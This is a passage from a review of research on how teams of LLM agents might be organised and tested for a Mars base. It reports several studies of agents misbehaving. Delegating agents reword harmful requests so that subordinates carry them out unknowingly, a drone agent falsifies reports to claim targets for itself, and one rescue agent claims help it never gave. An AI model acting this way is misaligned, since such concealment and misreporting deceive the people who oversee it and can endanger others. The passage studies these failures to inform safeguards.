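where the product covers every agent j whose messages i reads. The first term is the chance that an agent already holding the belief keeps it, and δ is the chance that it recovers. The second is the chance that an agent without the belief picks it up from at least one colleague, with probability β for each colleague who holds it.

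When few agents hold the belief, it tends to spread if βρ > δ, where ρ is the network's spectral radius, which measures how strongly its links can multiply an error. For a hub linked in both directions to five workers, ρ is √5, or about 2.2. For six agents who can all write to each other, it is 5. Xie and colleagues fitted β at 0.67 for a central structure and 0.37 for an open one, which puts βρ at about 1.5 and 1.9. Their fitted recovery rates, δ, were at most 0.025, so an error would spread in both structures.

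For a one-way chain, ρ is zero because nothing an agent says can return to it, but the chain still isn't safe. Each agent can pass the error to the next, and 92% of agents in the chain held the false belief by the end. The formula also gives every link the same β, so it doesn't account for a supervisor's claims being more persuasive than a worker's.

Since errors at the centre do the most harm, Xie and colleagues suggest checking the central agents most closely. They built a program that splits each message into separate claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. One setting seeks outside evidence for uncertain claims only when they come from agents that summarise, combine or decide. In every setting, the program kept the false claim out of the final result in at least 89% of runs. A base could likewise check its orchestrator's claims most closely.

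### What a subordinate doesn't know

Delegation can also remove the reason or conditions from an instruction, much as the summaries in the missing-approval experiment turned a firm stop into a caveat. If a valve agent is told to lower the pressure in Ring B, without the words "once the technician is out", the instruction looks ordinary to it. Huang and colleagues describe a related weakness of centralised teams, in which the agent that receives the request concentrates on dividing the job and overlooks that the request was unclear.

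*Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of loss with 49 requests that a model ought to refuse. In some runs, one agent handled each request alone, while in others it could delegate to a second agent on the same model, which saw only the instruction passed to it. When delegation was available, agents on four of the six models carried out a larger share of the requests in full.

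| Model | One agent | With delegation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31% | 78% |
| Qwen3-Max | 14% | 63% |
| GPT-5 | 22% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24% | 29% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20% | 4% |

With GPT-5, the delegating agent openly passed on a harmful purpose in only 2% of tasks. It usually reworded the request, and the subordinate then completed the work without seeing its purpose. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the delegating agent refused 71% of the requests outright, so the subordinate never received them. An extra layer can therefore conceal a harmful request or stop it, depending on the delegating agent.

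The comparison is not entirely fair to delegation, because the delegating agent was under pressure, such as a deadline, that the single agent did not face. Some of the increase may come from that pressure, though a Mars base would also have many deadlines.

Making an agent's instructions traceable did not reliably make it delegate more carefully. This safeguard, which Ying and colleagues call accountability tracing, reduced harmful delegation by DeepSeek-V3.2 from 65% to 6%, but with GPT-5 it raised the share of requests carried out in full from 37% to 53%.

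A relay can also distort information on purpose. In a game devised by Huang and colleagues, one drone could see the whole map and told another where to go. Both drones put the team's score first and their own score second. Over eight runs, the informed drone gave false values in 72 of its 128 reports, though nobody had told it to lie. It often made good targets look worse so that it could take them itself. This is a reason not to reward a hub for its own results, and to let the agents below it check its reports.

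### Spare agents and spare links

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ResMAS*, studied a simpler kind of fault, in which agents sometimes give random answers. Their agents discussed a problem for three rounds and then voted. If F(p) is the team's accuracy when each agent fails with probability p in each round, the team's resilience is

R = (1/F(0)) × ∫₀¹ F(p) dp.

A team whose accuracy fell in a straight line from its normal level to zero would have a resilience of 0.5. Because the formula divides by normal accuracy, a team with low normal accuracy can still have high resilience.

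In 30 randomly connected teams, resilience generally rose with the number of agents and links. With equal numbers of both, a layered hierarchy was more resilient than a team that relied on one central agent. A model trained to design resilient teams produced a network with no centre, in which every agent had the same number of links.

When a team's structure and instructions were both tuned for resilience, extra links between agents added little, and extra agents seem to have helped more. On a set of mathematics problems, ten agents scored 0.813 with 10 links and 0.806 with 30. Twenty agents scored 0.849 with 20 links and 0.853 with 60.

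This result applies best to jobs that several agents can do equally well, such as reading the same pressure trace. Voting works there because agents rarely make the same random mistake. Voting would not help if the only agent able to run the airlock failed, or if every agent had learned the same false belief.

Dochkina found that teams of 32 fully connected agents recovered the quality of their answers within one round of losing an agent, even one that served as a hub. Teams appear to cope better with losing a hub than with a hub that makes mistakes. Similarly, in the experiments on message faults, agents noticed missing messages far more often than incomplete ones.

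### Which structure for which fault?

Many of the results fit together once we ask what went wrong and where it began.

| What goes wrong | What happened in the experiments | What a base could do |
|---|---|---|
| One worker makes a mistake | A supervisor usually contained it | Send reports through an agent that checks them |
| Most workers share a mistake | The moderator followed them | Compare sensors and models that are likely to fail differently |
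| The central or senior agent is wrong | The mistake spread to nearly everyone below | Let someone outside the chain check the evidence and stop the action |
| Agents fail at random | Teams with evenly spread links coped best | Keep several agents on shared readings |
| The hub disappears | The team soon recovered | Name a backup and let the others keep working |

Whether a hub helps also depends on the task. It can help when people or agents can work on separate parts and someone has to combine them. If each step depends on the last, the burden of extra messages may outweigh the benefit of checking. Kim and colleagues fitted a formula to features like these, and it chose the best of their five structures for 87% of the configurations held back for testing. It was much worse at predicting actual scores on a new kind of task, so a crew could not rely on it for a Mars base.

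How strictly a team should define roles depends partly on how clear the job is. Huang and colleagues found that teams did well with very clear assignments, and also with very vague ones, because the agents then adapted. Teams did worst with half-defined roles, which clashed with the agents' efforts to adapt. For Ring B, this favours stating exactly who controls the hatch and leaving the search for the leak fairly open.

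Kim and colleagues counted completed tasks, Dochkina used a judge's ratings, and Xie and colleagues counted agents with a false belief. None of these experiments measured whether an outsider could tell who had made a decision and why. A chain of command could lower task completion and the judge's ratings and still be worth having on a Mars base, where someone has to answer for the result.

### Where the results still conflict

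The studies disagree about how large a team should be. Kim and colleagues found that the number of turns grew faster than the number of agents. Their fitted curve predicts about 157 turns for ten agents and seven for one. They conclude that a fixed budget is too small for more than three or four agents, although a team of seven did best in one of their tests. Dochkina found no loss of quality between 64 and 256 agents, but that test used the easiest tasks, about 45% of the agents in the largest team did nothing, and the cost was 4.6 times as high. A Mars base would have limited power and computing, so its conditions would be closer to those in Kim's study.

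The results of *Agent Mars* and Kim's study also differ on whether direct links between agents help a team that has a hub. Approved shortcuts made most *Agent Mars* teams faster, but Kim's hybrid teams needed 44 turns on average, compared with 28 for centralised teams, and were no more successful overall. Coordination failures rose from 1.8% to 12.4%. One possible reason is that a shortcut in *Agent Mars* replaces the route through the hub, while Kim's hybrid teams held peer discussions as well as the hub's rounds. In that case, a direct link from maintenance to life support would save time only if the two teams did not repeat the whole conversation with Operations.

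The findings on strong models are the hardest to reconcile. Dochkina's results suggest that more capable agents need less imposed structure. In the sepsis experiment, however, the most capable model had the largest safety gap, and appointing a safety lead helped where giving every coder freedom did not. The two experiments measured different things, and agents may be good at dividing up the work of writing a report but bad at noticing a danger that none of them is responsible for. A crew could let capable agents choose their own jobs during the search for a leak and still appoint a safety lead.

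## How much can a simulated base tell us about a real one?

Most of the agent teams compared so far existed only in software, so their bad decisions lowered a score but harmed no one. Researchers can compare ways of organising a team in a testbed, which is a simulated or staged operation. Each kind of testbed reproduces different parts of a base, and whether its results apply to Mars depends on which parts those are.

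### What each testbed makes real

*Agent Mars* reproduces the organisation of a base and the messages its members send. Wang acknowledges that the scripts leave out continuous physics, sensor noise and the precise timing of connected systems. For example, the leak in Ring B exists only as text in a prompt, so the ring does not keep losing air while the agents disagree about the hatch.

*CREW-Wildfire* (Hyun, Waytowich and Chen, 2025) describes a simulation in which agents respond to a wildfire that spreads while they act. How it spreads depends on the wind, slope and moisture on a randomly generated map.

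In *An AI Manager System to Mitigate Coordination Challenges for Distributed Human-Machine Teaming*, Cooke, Gorman and Liljenstolpe describe a testbed at Arizona State University where eight people acted out an operation spanning Earth, the Moon and Mars. One did a spacewalk in a virtual-reality headset, another repaired lunar equipment by copying a Lego model, and a third played an untrustworthy robot. A real wheeled robot stood in for a Mars rover. The radios recorded who talked to whom, and when.

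Cooke and colleagues used these records to measure how far the team departed from its routine. For each 60-second window they calculated the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the window that the team spent in state i, such as "the spacewalker is talking to the station". A team that stays in one state has an entropy of zero, and a team that keeps switching has a high one. After an emergency, the entropy jumps and then settles, and it settled sooner in the run where the players responded promptly.

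*A Distributed Teaming Testbed for Human-Machine Collaboration in Futuristic Space Missions* (Zahmat Doost, Yin and colleagues, 2025) also reports that resilient teams recovered faster. But in the runs that Cooke and colleagues describe, the script determined whether the players responded promptly or slowly. Those runs show that the method can distinguish prompt responses from slow ones, but they don't show what makes a team resilient.

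Crewed analogue missions give people more freedom and much more time. EconoTimes' *NASA Crew Ends 378-Day Mars Simulation at Houston Habitat* (2026) reports that the four volunteers in NASA's latest mission left their 1,700-square-foot (about 160-square-metre) habitat on 31 October, after more than a year inside. Loggins notes that it had no windows.

Teamwork can change over time. *What We Know About Team Dynamics for Long-Distance Space Missions*, a review of analogue research, compares five teams that repeatedly did a computer task requiring everyone to coordinate under time pressure. Three teams' efficiency stayed about the same. One team declined steadily, and another got much worse early on and then gradually improved. Accounts of the two troubled teams point to conflict and an ineffective division of roles. A simulation that restarts after a few minutes can't show a division of roles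 becoming less effective over time.

Hardware can also reveal problems that simulations miss. In a hardware-in-the-loop trial, real equipment works with a partly simulated world, as in the Ames demonstration with its real robot and simulated ammonia. In *ASTREA*, Mousist (2025) ran an LLM agent on a flight-proven type of computer aboard the International Space Station, where it supervised a program that controlled temperature. The agent had worked well on the ground, but in orbit it was at first too slow for the rapid cycle of heating and cooling. After Mousist synchronised it with the length of the orbit, it did better than the baseline.

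| Testbed | Conversation | Physics | People | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Mars | Agents write their own messages about a scripted event | Described in words | Played by a language model | Represented by software |
| CREW-Wildfire | Agents write their own messages | Simulated fire, wind and terrain | None in the published tests | Simulated |
| Arizona State testbed | Scripted | Partly simulated | Eight people following a script | Ground robot, radios, heart-rate sensors |
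| Crewed analogue missions | Unscripted | Earth's own, in a closed habitat | Volunteers, for up to a year or more | Habitat and its equipment |
| Hardware trials such as ASTREA | One agent supervising a controller | Real heating and cooling in orbit | No crew role described | Flight-proven type of computer |

No row combines a team of LLM agents with real people, free decisions and equipment that can fail.

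### Fighting a simulated wildfire

CREW-Wildfire comes closest to testing a team of agents in a dangerous place. Firefighters cut trees, spray water and rescue civilians. Bulldozers clear vegetation, drones search from the air, and helicopters carry people and water. The harder tasks need several types of agent because, for example, drones can't fight the fires they find.

The software can run more than 2,000 agents, but Hyun and colleagues tested teams of 3 to 15, partly because the text used by larger teams would have cost too much. They tested four published team designs, two with some form of leader and two without, in 410 runs. All the agents used GPT-4o. The table gives average scores for seven of the tasks.

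| Task | Agents | Best possible | Best team | Worst team | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut marked trees, small map | 3 | 18 | 18 | 14 | 0 |
| Fly firefighters to a target, large map | 14 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Rescue civilians from a known place, large map | 3 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Search for civilians and rescue them | 7 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Put out a fire at a known place | 8 | 0 | −593 | −636 | −520 |
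| Find a fire and suppress it | 8 | 0 | −1,063 | −1,063 | −1,063 |
| Fight the fire and rescue civilians | 15 | 0 | −5,516 | −5,572 | −5,503 |

The scores are negative because they subtract one point for each tree destroyed and 20 for each agent lost, plus 100 for each civilian lost in the last task. When the teams knew where the fire was, they scored worse than if they had stayed away, by a margin equal to the penalty for losing four to six of the eight firefighters. When they had to find the fire first, all four designs scored exactly the same as doing nothing, so they evidently had no effect on the fire.

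Scores on the fire tasks varied more between runs than between teams, so the comparison is convincing only if every team faced the same maps. The identical scores suggest that they did.

Leaders coped with simple jobs but failed to divide up complicated ones. For example, one sent several agents to the same tree instead of giving each a section of the firebreak. In the teams without a leader, every agent tried to take charge of the plan, and their messages became vague and repetitive. When the fire crossed a boundary, most agents kept to the old plan, and the fire often destroyed them. The equivalent on a base would be agents still working to the first estimate of the time left after a second crack in Ring B had doubled the leak.

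Hyun and colleagues also wanted to test how agents choose between conflicting goals, the ability that matters most in the dispute over the hatch. They could not score it because no team in the recorded runs encountered both the fire front and civilians in danger.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model might do far better. The zeros are also hard to interpret because the only comparison was doing nothing, so the experiment doesn't show whether a human team or a conventional program could have rescued anyone.

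### The fixed rule that saved 34 people

In *Can LLM Agents Solve Collaborative Tasks?* (2025), de Carvalho Silva and Macharet ran a rescue experiment that included a conventional program. Agents carried water, food and medicine to victims in different rooms. The agents knew the whole map, where every victim was and what each one needed. After every action, they told one another what they had done or planned to do.

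The program sent no messages. For each agent, it followed a fixed rule:

1. List the victims this agent can help.
2. Leave out any victim whom a closer agent can fully help.
3. Choose the victim with the most needs this agent can meet, taking distance into account.
4. Take the shortest route there and hand over the supplies.

The rule saved 34 of 35 victims, a total implied by the paper's percentages. The eight language models missed about 11 victims on average. The best, Cogito 32B, saved an average of 28.5 over two settings, and the worst saved 20. Some agents ended the mission early or followed each other from room to room. One acted as though it had helped a victim when it had not.

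The rule shows that the problem was easy. Without it, a reader could mistake 28.5 out of 35 for a good result on a hard problem. A baseline like this also helps a crew decide what to install. If a program does the job better, costs less and behaves the same way every time, the crew has little reason to use an agent.

The models reached urgent victims in fewer steps than the rule. But the rule used urgency only to break ties, and a version that put urgent victims first might have matched them. De Carvalho Silva and Macharet also ran each combination of map, team and model setting only once.

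The models in this study had 14 to 32 billion parameters, which was small even for 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what the best agents of late 2026 can do. Newer agents do much better against conventional programs. *AstroAgentBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave five agent systems two hours per case to plan satellite observations, communications and orbits. The best agent beat the reference results from specialist programs on four of the seven kinds of task and fell short on the other three.

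GPT-5.4 scored about 69 points both for scheduling communications and for planning stereo images, but the first score was 8 points above the specialist reference and the second was 27 below it. Without that reference, the agent would have seemed equally good at both tasks. Some weaker agents stopped once their plan was valid, even if it achieved nothing. A checker that only tests whether a plan has the required sections, like the one in *Agent Mars*, would not detect that failure.

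These agents wrote and ran their own planning programs. A crew could therefore combine an agent with a fixed rule by having the agent write the rule before the mission, so that people could test it long before a leak.

### Choosing from a list

*A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (2026) tested language models on decisions closer to those a crew would face. De Curtò, Schneider and colleagues wrote ten scenarios about faults in spacecraft and other remote machines. Each scenario gave the model the communication delay, the time available, a quantitative description of the fault, and a fixed set of options. Engineering calculations determined the right answer.

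Three models answered each scenario three times at each of two levels of randomness, for 180 answers in all. Llama-3.3-70B chose correctly in 80% of the scenarios, Qwen3 in 60% and DeepSeek-V3 in 50%. All three are well behind the current best models.

The 180 answers are weaker evidence than they seem because the models nearly always repeated their answers, so each result effectively rests on ten scenarios. If those ten were a random sample of possible faults, a score of 8 out of 10 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from 44 to 97%, and the ranking of the three models could be due to chance.

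In one scenario, the clocks drifted in a swarm of 100 tiny spacecraft near Jupiter. Llama and Qwen both chose to correct the clocks immediately, with a stated confidence of 92%. The right answer was to tolerate the drift, because the correction would take eight minutes and lose more science than it saved. In another scenario, a buoy on Saturn's moon Titan was 10% short of power, and DeepSeek chose to continue all the buoy's scientific work.

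The models' average confidence was 84% when they were right and 82% when they were wrong, so a crew could not use it to decide when to trust them. De Curtò and colleagues recommend majority votes instead, but in the clock scenario a vote among the three models would have produced the wrong answer because two of them made the same mistake.

The baseline in this test always took the most cautious option and scored 0%, so that option was never correct. Even random guessing would do better on average. Scenarios for a crewed base should include some where the right decision is to stop.

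The average answer took 1.96 seconds, just under the two-second limit the researchers set for a spacecraft's computer. But the models ran on a cloud service, so the test does not show that a spacecraft could run them that fast. The slow responses in Mousist's trial, by contrast, came from hardware in orbit.

A fixed list of options also removes much of the work of a decision, so a model could score 100% on such a test and still be a poor member of a team. Someone has already noticed the fault, collected the evidence and worked out what the crew could do. If a question about Ring B offered "close the hatch" and "wait ten minutes", the model would not have to find out that a technician was inside. It would not need permission or have to get the order to the right machine, and its choice would not affect the next question.

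### What a valid test would need

To test accountable coordination, an experiment would need at least these features:

- Messages arrive late, and some never arrive. Otherwise, sending everything through a hub will look cheaper than it is.
- Supplies run out during the run. A team that argues about the hatch should find less air in Ring B afterwards.
- Failures spread. If the power team switches off a pump to save the battery, the life-support team should have to deal with the result.
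- People hold real authority. They can refuse an agent's plan, and they have to explain their decisions afterwards.
- A conventional program and a single agent attempt the same task.
- Each kind of team does many runs, with varied events, and the researchers publish how much the results differ.
- The results include traceability as well as speed, measured by asking outsiders to reconstruct decisions from the log.

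For the last of these, the experimenters need their own record of who made each decision, separate from the team's log, to check the answers against.

The table applies the list to two of the testbeds.

| Feature | Agent Mars | Arizona State testbed |
|---|---|---|
| Late and lost messages | Mentioned in the scripts but not simulated | Delay simulated between Earth and the Mars rover |
| Supplies that run out | Numbers in the scripts | A threat to the oxygen supply, as part of the story |
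| Failures that spread | Described at the start of a run | Written into the script |
| People with real authority | None | People take part, but the script decides for them |
| Program and single agent for comparison | Neither | Neither; routine runs serve as the baseline |
| Repeated runs with error bars | 20 runs of each script, averages only | One prompt and one slow run compared in detail |
| Traceability | Logs messages, but nobody tests whether a reader can trace a decision | Logs who talked to whom, which does not identify who decided |

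Neither testbed yet meets every requirement on the list, and neither was built only for this purpose. Cooke and colleagues wanted to know whether sensors could detect trouble in a team. A script suits that aim because the researchers know exactly when the trouble starts. To study authority with the same equipment, they would have to let the players make their own decisions.

*Agent Mars* needs a simulated environment that responds to its agents' actions. Wang proposes connecting it to detailed computer models of the base's power, heat, air and water, and adding bandwidth limits, lost messages and the communication delay to Earth. Wang also suggests runs covering several Martian days, in which unfinished work and earlier promises could build up.

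Even if a test had all seven features, its results would apply most directly to the conditions it reproduced. Upasani, Mosonyi and colleagues (2025), in *Communication Delays in Cislunar Space*, planned an experiment with delays of up to 12 seconds because they did not think results from Mars-like delays would apply directly to the Moon. Mars-like delays rule out live guidance from Earth, so people do a different kind of work. Results from wildfires or satellite schedules should be applied to a Mars base with the same caution.

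### Finding a gap and measuring a risk

Simulations are already useful for finding mistakes in a plan. If nobody is authorized to close the hatch in even one run, the rules have a gap. A crew could find some gaps just by reading the roster, such as the possibility that the airlock operator and backup are both out of reach during a leak. A rehearsal might reveal less obvious conflicts, such as two procedures that need the same person at the same time.

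Wang suggests using *Agent Mars* to rehearse routine and emergency procedures and to produce transcripts for training. These uses don't require the simulated agents to behave exactly like a crew. If a run turns up a problem, people can check it against the written rules and then try the procedure themselves. Some of the problems will be false alarms caused by an agent's mistake, which take some time to check but don't endanger anyone.

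A single run without problems is weak evidence that a team is reliable. To show with 95% confidence that a team fails in fewer than one run in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 runs in a row without a failure. The runs would also have to cover different leaks, since repeating one scripted leak 3,000 times would mostly test how the team handles that leak.

Even then, the result would be a failure rate for the simulation. The rate on a real base is

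P(failure) = Σ P(s) × P(failure in s),

where the sum covers every situation s that the base might face. A good simulation can estimate the second factor for the situations it includes. Suppose a team fails in 1% of slow leaks and 50% of fast ones. If one leak in 100 is fast, the team fails in about 1.5% of leaks, but if one in ten is fast, it fails in about 6%. Nobody knows how often a leak on a Mars base would be fast, because nobody has run one. The sum also includes situations that no one has thought to simulate, and running the existing scripts more often will not reveal how common or how dangerous those are.
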